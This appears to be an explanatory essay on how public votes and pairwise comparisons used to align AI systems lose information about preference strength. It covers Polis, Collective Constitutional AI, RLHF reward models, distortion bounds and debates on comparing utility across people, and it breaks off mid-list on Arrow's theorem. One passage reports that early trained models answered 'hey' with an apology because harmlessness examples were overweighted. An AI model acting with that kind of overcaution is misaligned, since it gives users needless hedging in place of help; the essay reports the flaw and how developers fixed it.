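# Preference intensity and interpersonal comparability in public ratings of AI behavior

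## What votes and comparisons record about a preference

Preference intensity is how strongly a person prefers one option to another. It now matters in practice in artificial intelligence because developers ask the public how chatbots should behave, and some use the answers in training. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

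Public ratings of AI behavior usually ask participants to vote on whether they agree with a rule or to compare two answers and pick the better one. Both methods record which side a participant favors but not how strongly. Two participants on the same side give the same response, even if one would barely notice the difference and the other would stop using the product over it.

### From an answer to a training signal

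A language model that has learned only from internet text may produce repetitive or harmful output, so developers train it further on human judgments. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those picks to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

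Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Two responses answer the question, but only the first adds a warning to check with a pharmacist. A participant who picks the first response adds one row of data, which records the prompt, the two responses and which one won, but not how much the choice mattered to them.

Public input can also enter through written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, people write a list of principles (the "constitution"), and a language model uses one or more of them to compare two responses to a prompt. The model's probability of choosing each response becomes a training example for the reward model. A vote on a rule and a choice between two answers therefore both end up as a score, but the vote on a rule goes through more steps, and each step can lose information about the voter's preference.

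### What a Polis vote keeps

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected their votes on Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. Participants see short statements one at a time and respond to each with agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If a participant never saw a statement, the software fills the cell with the average of the votes that others cast on it, so fractions appear only where a participant did not vote.

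*Votes*, a documentation page by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, calls the coarse coding "intentional" and explains that it suits the platform's algorithms. Those algorithms compress the table of votes into a two-dimensional map, sort participants into between two and five opinion groups, and look for statements that all the groups tend to support. The direction of each vote may well be enough to draw such a map. Small and colleagues concede that Polis does less well when people have to rank or prioritise, and they left for future work a button that would let participants mark a statement as important to them.

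Five years on, the card still offers three responses. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with about 6.9 million votes between them. The software does compute a quantity named "importance", which helps to decide which statements participants see next, but nobody is asked for it. It comes from the votes:

$$\text{importance} = (1-p)\,(E+1)\,a$$

Here *p* is the share of passes, *a* is the share of agreement (both slightly smoothed), and *E* is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map. A high score means many people agreed, few passed, and the statement helps to separate the groups. The score has little to do with importance in the everyday sense. Gelauff calculates that, with ten votes each and the same *E*, a statement everyone agrees with gets 121 times the display priority of one everyone disagrees with, so a proposal that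 all ten voters found outrageous would count as unimportant.

### From 38,252 votes to 75 sentences

The 2023 exercise carried such votes all the way into a trained model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275. The team then ranked these by group-aware consensus, a Polis measure that multiplies together the estimated share of agreement in each opinion group *g*:

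$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

There were two groups. A statement with 90% support in one and 85% in the other scores 0.765, while one with 95% and 75% scores about 0.71. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number it had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which would have included the first statement but not the second. After merging similar statements, the team reworded each one as an instruction that begins "Choose the response that...". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles.

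Polis didn't collect how much anyone cared about a statement, and the cut-off discarded how widely people agreed with it. A principle just above the 0.723 threshold entered the constitution with the same weight as one at the maximum of 0.96. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted statements equally although some principles probably matter more to people than others. They mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using its consensus score to set how often training draws on it. That would have preserved the breadth of agreement, but it would still have treated weak and strong agreement alike.

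Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account of the project, describes a related problem with balancing harmlessness and helpfulness. Early versions of the trained models answered the prompt "hey" with an apology for their previous responses, because harmlessness examples made up too much of the training data. The team fixed this by reducing the weight on those examples in light of human evaluations. The developers had to decide for themselves how much harmlessness should count against helpfulness, because the public's votes did not record the strength of people's preferences.

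### Order and size

Votes and comparisons are ordinal data, which record only the order in which a person ranks the options. Cardinal data also record the size of the gaps between options, so it makes sense to say that one gap is twice as large as another. If a participant ranks three responses in the order X, Y, Z, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe that ranking equally well. Read as cardinal data, the second set of scores would indicate a much stronger preference for X over Y.

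*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) sorts the opinions that platforms collect into approvals, rankings and scores. A Polis vote is an approval. When the vote is on a rule for an AI system, it in effect compares an assistant that follows the rule with one that does not, so a participant who agrees with two rules has not indicated which matters more. All Our Ideas, another open-source platform, collects that information by showing two statements and asking which is better. In June 2023 about 1,000 Americans used it to rank priorities for AI safety, in a process that Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reported to OpenAI. Anthropic's team also built a prototype on All Our Ideas but abandoned it at the last minute in favour of Polis. The prototype would have let them rank the rules by priority, but not measure how much more one rule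 mattered than another.

Some projects do ask participants how strong their preferences are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had participants from 75 countries rate chatbot responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. They chose ratings partly because ratings can be converted to rankings but not the other way around. OpenAI's collective alignment work used a scale from −10 to 10, on which participants rated criteria that a response might meet. Each rating is a signed strength. A positive number means "do this", a negative one means "avoid this", and the distance from zero shows the intensity, or how much the participant cares.

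A numeric rating is not necessarily cardinal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that on a five-point scale a 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1. Whether the step from 20 to 40 on a slider represents the same difference in preference as the step from 60 to 80 depends on how the person used the slider.

### Scores out of choices

One objection is that plain comparisons may already contain information about preference strength, because reward models learn numerical scores from them, and the gaps between those scores vary in size.

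The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to about 90%. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by finding the scores that make the observed comparison results most probable. If A wins a share *p* of its comparisons with B, A's best-fitting lead is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

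The size of the gap is therefore a restatement of how often people chose A. It measures strength only if people choose more consistently when they care more, and Whitfill and Slocum give a case where they don't. Nearly everybody would choose a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with one. Nearly everybody would also choose accurate health information over dangerously wrong medical advice. The two choice rates are about the same, so Bradley–Terry assigns about the same gap. In practice even the rate is usually missing, because most preference datasets hold a single comparison for each pair of responses. (Whitfill and Slocum go further and prove that no training method that sees only ordinal data can always find the best model.)

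A second difficulty arises when there are many participants. Conitzer and colleagues note that RLHF assumes everyone's choices reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. Under that assumption, disagreement between people who want different things also counts as noise.

### One hundred participants and a medication warning

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks 100 participants whether an assistant should add a warning to its answers about medication. Option A is to add the warning and option B is to leave it out. (The subject is realistic, since one of the 58 principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude before the public exercise was to avoid any impression of medical authority.) Sixty participants mildly prefer A. They rarely ask about medicines and think a warning can't hurt. Forty strongly prefer B, perhaps because they take several medicines every day and have read the warning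 hundreds of times. We can write each person's preference as the difference in utility between the two options, where utility is a number for how good an option is for that person.

| Participants | Preferred option | Gap per person | Votes | Summed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A: add the warning | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |
| 40 | B: leave it out | 0.8 | 40 | 32 |

A wins the vote 60 to 40. B wins on summed gaps, 32 to 6.

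A reward model trained on one comparison per participant ranks the responses as the vote does. It scores A above B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and the language model learns to add the warning. If the intensities were swapped, so that the 60 cared a great deal and the 40 hardly at all, the summed gaps would be 48 for A and 4 for B, but the reward model's gap would still be 0.41.

The consensus rule of 2023 would have produced neither result, and the constitution would not have mentioned medication warnings. The statement in favor of the warning would score 0.36 if 60% of each opinion group supported it, and close to 0 if the two camps formed the two groups. Both scores are far below 0.723, and the opposite statement would do no better. The rule protects a minority from being outvoted only when the minority is large enough or forms its own group, and forty people with a faint dislike of warnings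 would block the principle just as effectively.

### Two questions about strength

Concluding that the vote was wrong and B is the better policy confuses two questions. The first is whether a participant cares more about medication warnings than about, say, the assistant's tone, which depends only on that participant's own preferences. The second is whether a participant who wants the warning removed cares more than another participant who wants it kept. This is an interpersonal comparison, and it is much harder to answer.

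Measuring how strongly each person holds a preference does not establish how to compare that strength between people. Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences in their argument as those of a single party, the model's developer, and expressly set aside the problem of combining different people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues collected slider scores partly to capture intensity, but they acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

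Comparing the totals of 32 and 6 requires assuming that a gap of 0.8 for one person is eight times as large as a gap of 0.1 for another. Nothing in the example justifies this assumption. Suppose the 40 opponents of the warning use large numbers for everything, and we correct for this by dividing all their utilities by 20. Each of them still prefers B and cares about warnings as much as before relative to tone or anything else. But their gaps are now 0.04 each and sum to 1.6, so A wins on total utility as well as on votes. B has the larger total only if each opponent's gap of 0.8 is worth more than 0.15 on the scale used by the other 60.

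## What is lost when strength is discarded

The totals of 32 and 6 depended on a comparison between people, but discarding strength also loses information about a single person. Someone can answer every comparison honestly and still leave a developer unable to tell which of two models that person would rather have.

### One person, many prompts

Whitfill and Slocum treat a model as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and they assume a person has a consistent preference order over whole models. The developer can choose only from a set of feasible models, since training starts from an existing network and does not change it much. Their impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm using only ordinal data, however many comparisons they contain, can find the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every preference order.

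Suppose two models are feasible and differ on only two prompts, a question about drug interactions and a request for a birthday poem. Model 1 answers the question better, and Model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both points, but one cares more about the drug question and wants Model 1, while the other runs a greeting card company and wants Model 2. They would label any pair of responses the same way, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm that receives the same data returns the same model to both, so one developer gets the model they did not want.

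The data lack an exchange rate between prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's own illustration, one model wins two prompts out of three by 0.2 each, and its rival wins the third by 100 because it corrects a critical medical error. Counting wins favors the first model, and adding up the gaps favors the second. (Their remedy is to ask people what they would pay for the better response, which puts all prompts on one scale.)

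The theorem matters only when improving the response to one prompt makes the response to another worse. If some feasible model gave the preferred response to every prompt, comparisons alone would be enough to find it. Such a model is probably rare in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

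The theorem concerns a single party's preference, but it also implies that the data would not reveal preference strength even if the public were unanimous. If a thousand participants agreed on which answer was better in every pair, and on how much each pair mattered, their data would still show only which answers they preferred.

### Many people, one score

Disagreement among raters adds a separate problem. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response but not the identity of the person who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot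 to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also work out what the reward model computes in such a case. If the comparisons cover all pairs of options equally, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The Borda count is an old voting rule, and nobody chose it for this purpose. It follows from the way the Bradley–Terry model fits its scores. Fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

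$$\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

The left side adds up the shares of comparisons that option *a* won. The right side rises with *a*'s score, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

With two options, Borda count gives the same ranking as majority voting, which is why the reward model in the medication example matched the vote. With a third option, the two methods can give different results. Let option C leave out the warning and also cut the answer to one line. Suppose the 60 rank the options A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. Everybody puts B above C, and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

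| Option | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A: add the warning | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B: leave it out | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C: leave it out, one-line answer | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B now gets the highest score. B also has the larger total utility, but only by coincidence, because the table would be the same if the 60 had the strong preferences and the 40 the weak ones. The gap between A's and B's Borda scores depends on how many options people rank between them, and the developer chooses the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's own list. A person's favorite is at the top of their list whether they like it a little or a lot. Borda count therefore gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students, though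 Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Participants may exaggerate when asked how strong their preferences are, but they can already gain by misreporting a plain ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no way of fitting comparison data recovers average utility in general, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same comparisons. Comparisons can still reveal that judges disagree. The researchers' method fits a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single number. They tried it on a dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The responses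 themselves explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on each half separately, and only 53% when it was trained on both halves without labels to distinguish them. A developer can use a wide distribution to detect a conflict, but not to determine which side has more at stake.

### When weak preferences waver

The people in these examples always choose what they prefer. Real people sometimes pick the response they like less, probably more often when they hardly care. This inconsistency carries information about how strong their preferences are.

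*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) builds this into its model. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference between two options' scores is β times the gap between that person's utilities for them, where β measures how reliably choices follow preferences. At β = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as β grows people come closer to choosing their preferred option every time. The next table applies the formula to the medication example, with its gaps of 0.1 and 0.8.

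| β | The 60 pick A | The 40 pick B | A's share of all comparisons | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 69% | 44% | B |
| 5 | 62% | 98% | 38% | B |
| 10 | 73% | almost 100% | 44% | B |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 53% | A |
| no noise | 100% | 100% | 60% | A |

Choices reflect the strength of preferences only when people with weak preferences sometimes choose against them. At β = 5, about 23 of the 60 mild supporters of the warning pick the version without it (B), while only one of the 40 opponents picks the version with it (A). B therefore wins, as it does when the gaps are summed. At β = 20, the mild supporters choose consistently enough for A to win. The winner changes at about β = 16.

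Strength of preference shows up only in the totals, not in any single row of the data, and reading the totals as strength requires that everyone have the same β. The formula contains β and the utility gap only as a product, so a careful person with a small gap can produce the same data as a careless person with a large one. Suppose the 60 take their time (β = 20) and the 40 click through quickly (β = 5). A's share rises to 54% and A wins, although no one's utilities have changed. The comparison between people therefore depends on an assumption about how attentive they are.

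Weak preferences can also be steady. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling error, almost nobody wavers or minds much. Participants who vote on general rules, as they did on Polis in 2023, may well have settled opinions on questions they rarely think about, in which case the bottom row of the table applies.

### How bad the worst case is

Gölz and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity called distortion. For a given population, they divide the average utility of the best option by the average utility of the option the method picks when it has unlimited comparisons. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A method with a distortion of 1 would always pick the best option.

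The ratio depends on where zero lies as well as on the gaps between A and B. If the 60 value A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the 40 value A at 0 and B at 0.8, then choosing A yields an average of 0.06 when B would have yielded 0.32, a ratio of 5.3. If the 60 value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the 40 value A at 0.2 and B at 1, the gaps stay the same, but the averages become 0.68 for A and 0.94 for B, and the ratio drops to 1.4. A distortion figure is therefore only a guarantee about proportions on an assumed scale.

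When each person answers one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

once the number of options is large. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. The population that forces the loss is easy to build. Let about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group picks the special response over any other 99.3% of the time. The large group leans against it so slightly that it still picks it 48.8% of the time. These two effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.025 against 0.010 for the rest, yet the data look like coin flips, and no method can do better than guess which response is special.

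The cause is that the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 1 is a hundred times as large as a gap of 0.01, but it moves the choice rate away from 50% by only about 39 times as much, a shortfall of a factor of 2.5. The flattening gets worse as β rises, so the bound grows roughly as β/2, without limit. As β approaches 0, the bound approaches 1, which oddly implies that unreliable judges are best, but a developer needs far more of their comparisons to detect anything through the noise.

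Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed alternative to RLHF, reaches the bound exactly. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Even the mix with the highest average utility cannot beat it, and the curve limits how much higher that mix's average utility can be when it does not win. Gölz and colleagues calculate that if people choose their least preferred response over their favorite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee is 2.34. They consider that quite reasonable for a worst case.

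Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. Their upper limit grows with β squared and, at β = 5, is about 6.4. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lower that limit to twice the best possible bound, or about 5.1. They also find that discarding part of the order can greatly increase distortion. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, distortion can grow exponentially with β until the number of options caps it.

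These figures apply when training can move the model anywhere. In practice developers keep it close to its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their three-response example, nearly all comparisons involve *c*, the majority's favorite. The majority gets a little utility from *a* and none from *b*, while a tiny minority wants only *b*. Both *a* and *b* lose to *c* almost every time, but the minority's votes can give *b* a slightly better record than *a*, and so a higher score. If the starting model almost never produces *c*, training can only choose between *a* and *b*, and it promotes *b*, which hardly anyone wants. DPO has the same flaw in this analysis, but Nash learning's guarantee still holds.

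A later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, responds to the exponential result by analyzing RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning rewards limited to a fixed range. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab worked on both this paper and the original result. The construction with three responses requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the ones the starting model produces, which a developer can check for. The lower bound of about 2.5 doesn't depend on such a mismatch, so better engineering of RLHF doesn't remove it.

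### When the loss does no harm

Majority voting and summed gaps pick the same side whenever strength is unrelated to the side people take, because the average gap is then the same on both sides and the larger side has the larger total. In the medication example, the 40 need an average gap more than 1.5 times that of the 60 (60 divided by 40) to overturn the vote, and theirs is eight times as large. In a 51–49 split, a factor of 1.05 is enough, while in a 90–10 split the minority needs more than 9. A developer who can collect strength on only a few questions should therefore start with close votes and with questions where one side clearly has more at stake.

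Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of options. A reward model ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each (with a mild condition on its shape). Ordinary differences in taste might come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example does not, because family income enormously changes the value of one response and hardly affects the value of the others.

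The loss is also smaller when the model can give people who share a preference the response they prefer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model serve different responses to different groups of users, such as those whose settings reveal something about them. With one comparison per user, their method matches the optimal bound of Gölz and colleagues in every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the model can serve it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone. Simulated choices cannot show whether real choices carry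 any information about preference strength, but the coffee ratings suggest that typical losses are much smaller than the worst case.

For the medication warning, this would mean showing it to the 60 and hiding it from the 40. A developer can't do this if it wants one rule for everyone, which is what a public constitution is.

### Adding a little strength back

A developer who needs one rule can ask for slightly more than a ranking. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies rankings in which voters can mark a step as "strongly preferred". Its results use distances instead of utilities: people and options are points in a space, people prefer nearer options, and the best option has the smallest total distance to everyone. This places all voters on one scale from the start, since the difference between a person's distances to two options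 can't exceed the distance between those options. With plain rankings, the best guarantee for a rule that does not use chance is 3, meaning the chosen option's total distance is at most three times the smallest possible.

A voter's preference counts as strong if the preferred option is at most α times as far from the voter as the other, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If voters must mark every strong preference, an unmarked preference is moderate, but if marking is voluntary, it could be strong or moderate.

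The medication example illustrates the difference. Suppose α is ½, the 40 mark their preference for B as strong, and the 60 leave theirs unmarked. For two options, Abbaszadeh and colleagues propose choosing the one with the smaller worst-case ratio.

| What participants report | Worst case if A wins | Worst case if B wins | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 2.33 | 4.00 | A |
| Votes with mandatory marks | 2.33 | 1.54 | B |
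| Votes with voluntary marks | 2.33 | 2.75 | A |

With votes only, the worst case for B is that the 60 who voted for A are exactly at A and the 40 who voted for B are halfway between the options. The total distance from raters to the chosen option is then four times as large for B as for A. If raters must mark strong preferences, this case is ruled out, because anyone at A would have had to mark one and none of the 60 did. If marking is voluntary, the 60 may simply not have bothered, so the worst case remains possible. The same 40 marks therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the 60 missing marks show weak preferences.

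With more options, mandatory marks bring the guarantee below 3, and by a fair amount if strong steps come early in people's rankings. If α is ⅓ and everyone's first strong step comes right after their second choice, the guarantee is 2.33. If nobody feels strongly about anything, it approaches 3 as the number of options grows. Voluntary marks leave the guarantee at 3, since everyone might decline to use them.

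That does not make voluntary marks useless. Abbaszadeh and colleagues also calculate the price of ignoring intensities, which compares the worst case of the best choice made without looking at the marks with that of the best choice made with them. For voluntary marks it is at least

$$\frac{3}{2\alpha^{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor}+1}$$

where *m* is the number of options and the brackets round *m*/2 down. With α = ½ this is 2 for four options and about 2.8 for ten. A developer who adds an optional "this matters a lot to me" button cannot promise a better result in advance, but could do considerable damage by collecting the answers and then discarding them.

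Another low-effort way to ask how strong people's preferences are is to have them sort options into bands by how much they value them. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) analyzes this method for choosing one option or a whole set, as a team does when it picks dozens of principles from a longer list. All voters use the same cut-offs. For each voter, the rule credits an option with the lowest value in its band, then adds up the credits and picks the highest total.

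Without noise, and with each person's utilities adding up to 1, no deterministic rule based on rankings of *m* options can guarantee a distortion lower than the order of *m*². Adding a single cut-off reduces this to the order of *m*, or √*m* if the rule can randomize. About log *m* cut-offs keep the distortion below a constant, however many options there are. For 100 options, the deterministic rule's guaranteed distortion falls from 400 with one cut-off to 28 with two, 12 with three and about 4 with seven. Most of the benefit comes from the first few cut-offs, which is encouraging if people can't report their utilities precisely.

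When there are few cut-offs, their positions can change which option wins. In the medication example, the 60 might value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45 on this scale, and the 40 might value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. A single cut-off at ½ reproduces the vote, with 60 approvals for A and 40 for B. With a single cut-off at ¾, the 60 approve of neither option and the 40 approve only of B, so B wins. With cut-offs at both ½ and ¼, B wins by 35 credits to 30.

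Requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1 also affects how much each person counts. Someone who would be equally happy with any of ten responses can give each only 0.1, while someone who wants just one can give it the full 1. The proofs need some such rule to put people on a common scale, but they do not show that the rule is fair, which is a moral question.

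## What it takes to compare strength between people

Making each person's utilities add up to 1 is one of many ways to put people on a common scale. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether any evidence could show that one of those ways is correct.

### Robbins and the missing test

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so a rich person values it less than a poor person does, and moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that one person can value an extra pound less as they get richer, but he rejected the conclusion that a rich person values it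 less than a poor person does.

Robbins argued that nobody can test whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. If they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbor gets from £2,000, asking the two men won't settle it, because each may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and introspection gives each man access only to his own mind. Robbins concluded that ranking one person's preference above another's in importance is "essentially normative".

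Western democracies assume for some purposes, such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins considered this a useful but unprovable convention. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, people could call his view hateful but could not show that it was false. Similarly, in the medication example, if the 60 insist that their 0.1 is as strong as the other side's 0.8, watching how either group chooses will not show whether they are right.

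In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins wanted economists to go on assuming that people have equal capacity for satisfaction, as long as they admitted that the assumption was an ethical one. He described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and opened the comment by calling the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Later writers often credit him with banning comparisons of utility between people from economics. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* corrects this by quoting the comment, although the school of economics that Mises Wire promotes does reject such comparisons.

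John Harsanyi, an economist who spent decades defending comparisons between people, thought that Robbins and others had exaggerated the difficulty. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He might guess wrong, but a question can be meaningful even if people sometimes answer it wrongly. Harsanyi granted that some comparisons may be impossible to make, such as with people who claim to love a very esoteric form of abstract art that doesn't move him.

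Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also accepts that such comparisons are imprecise. Someone who is safe and healthy is plainly better off than someone dying of hemorrhagic fever, but it is hard to say which of two people in similar circumstances is happier. Ratings of AI behavior include both easy and hard comparisons. A user who could be poisoned by a drug interaction has more at stake than one who finds an extra sentence irritating. It is much harder to tell whether one user's dislike of a chatty tone is stronger than another's fondness for it.

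### An arbitrary zero and unit

Gaps between one person's utilities can have a clear meaning without any comparison between people. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such utilities from a person's choices under risk.

In this example, Ana is one of the 60 who want the medication warning (A), and Ben is one of the 40 who want to leave it out (B). Both of them like another option, D, least, in which the assistant refuses to answer questions about medication. Each person's scale puts their favorite at 1 and D at 0. Ana is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D, so B gets 0.9 on her scale. Ben is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of B and an 80% chance of D, so A gets 0.2 on his.

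Their gaps between A and B are still 0.1 and 0.8, but we can now use the numbers to predict choices. Ben's gap between B and A is larger than his gap between A and D, so he would choose a coin toss between B and D over getting A for certain.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was arbitrary, however. If *U* predicts a person's choices between gambles, so does every scale of the form

$$U' = aU + b, \qquad a > 0$$

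where *a* changes the unit and *b* moves the zero. Multiply all of Ana's utilities by 10, and she is still indifferent between B at 9 and a 90% chance of A at 10.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ana, times 10 | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: add the warning | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| B: leave it out | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| D: refuse to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

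The sum is highest for B on Ana's first scale and for A on her second. We cannot tell which scale to use from any gamble that either person accepts or refuses.

Moving Ana's zero does not affect this contest, because it adds the same amount to every option's total. But it can affect rules that protect the worst-off person, such as the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle when applied to utilities. On the first scales, the worse-off person has 0.2 under A and 0.9 under B, so maximin picks B. Subtracting 3 from all of Ana's utilities makes her the worse-off person under both options, with −2 under A and −2.1 under B, so maximin picks A. Harsanyi makes the general point that adding up utilities requires comparable differences, while maximin requires comparable levels.

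Kopec and Wang's *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a set of slides for a Harvard course, contrasts utilities with temperatures. A formula converts 68°F into 20°C, but no simple conversion links two people's utility scales. People have no shared object to measure, as two thermometers do when placed in the same glass of water. The slides also describe how computer scientists often assume that utilities are comparable, including when they calculate distortion, while most economists deny that such comparisons are possible. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* defends the comparisons as legitimate in the theory of voting. A theorist can at least stipulate how strongly imaginary voters feel, which a developer with real participants cannot do.

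Gambles may also not measure strength at all. Harsanyi reports an objection from Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow that these utilities merely reflect people's attitudes to gambling. Ana's 0.9 could mean that she hardly minds losing the warning, or that she minds a lot but hates taking risks.

### What richer ratings add

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, worked out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) what a group can decide with different amounts of information about utility. He classified these amounts by which changes to the utility numbers leave their meaning the same. The fewer such changes, the more information the numbers carry.

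| Information | Changes that make no difference | What a rule can use | Medication example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Any change that keeps each person's order | Who prefers what | A wins 60 to 40 |
| Cardinal, no comparison | A separate unit and zero for each person | Also the relative sizes of one person's own gaps | A still wins 60 to 40 if the rule looks only at A and B |
| Comparable units | One unit for everyone, a separate zero for each | Also sums of gaps across people | B wins 32 to 6 |
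| Full comparability | One unit and one zero for everyone | Also who is worse off | B wins on sums, and on maximin if Ana and Ben are typical |

A consultation that replaces votes with well-designed cardinal ratings moves from the first row to the second. Sen proved that this move does not escape the best-known obstacle to group decisions, Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule based on individual rankings can meet all of these conditions:

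- The rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X and Y (independence).
- No single person always gets their way.

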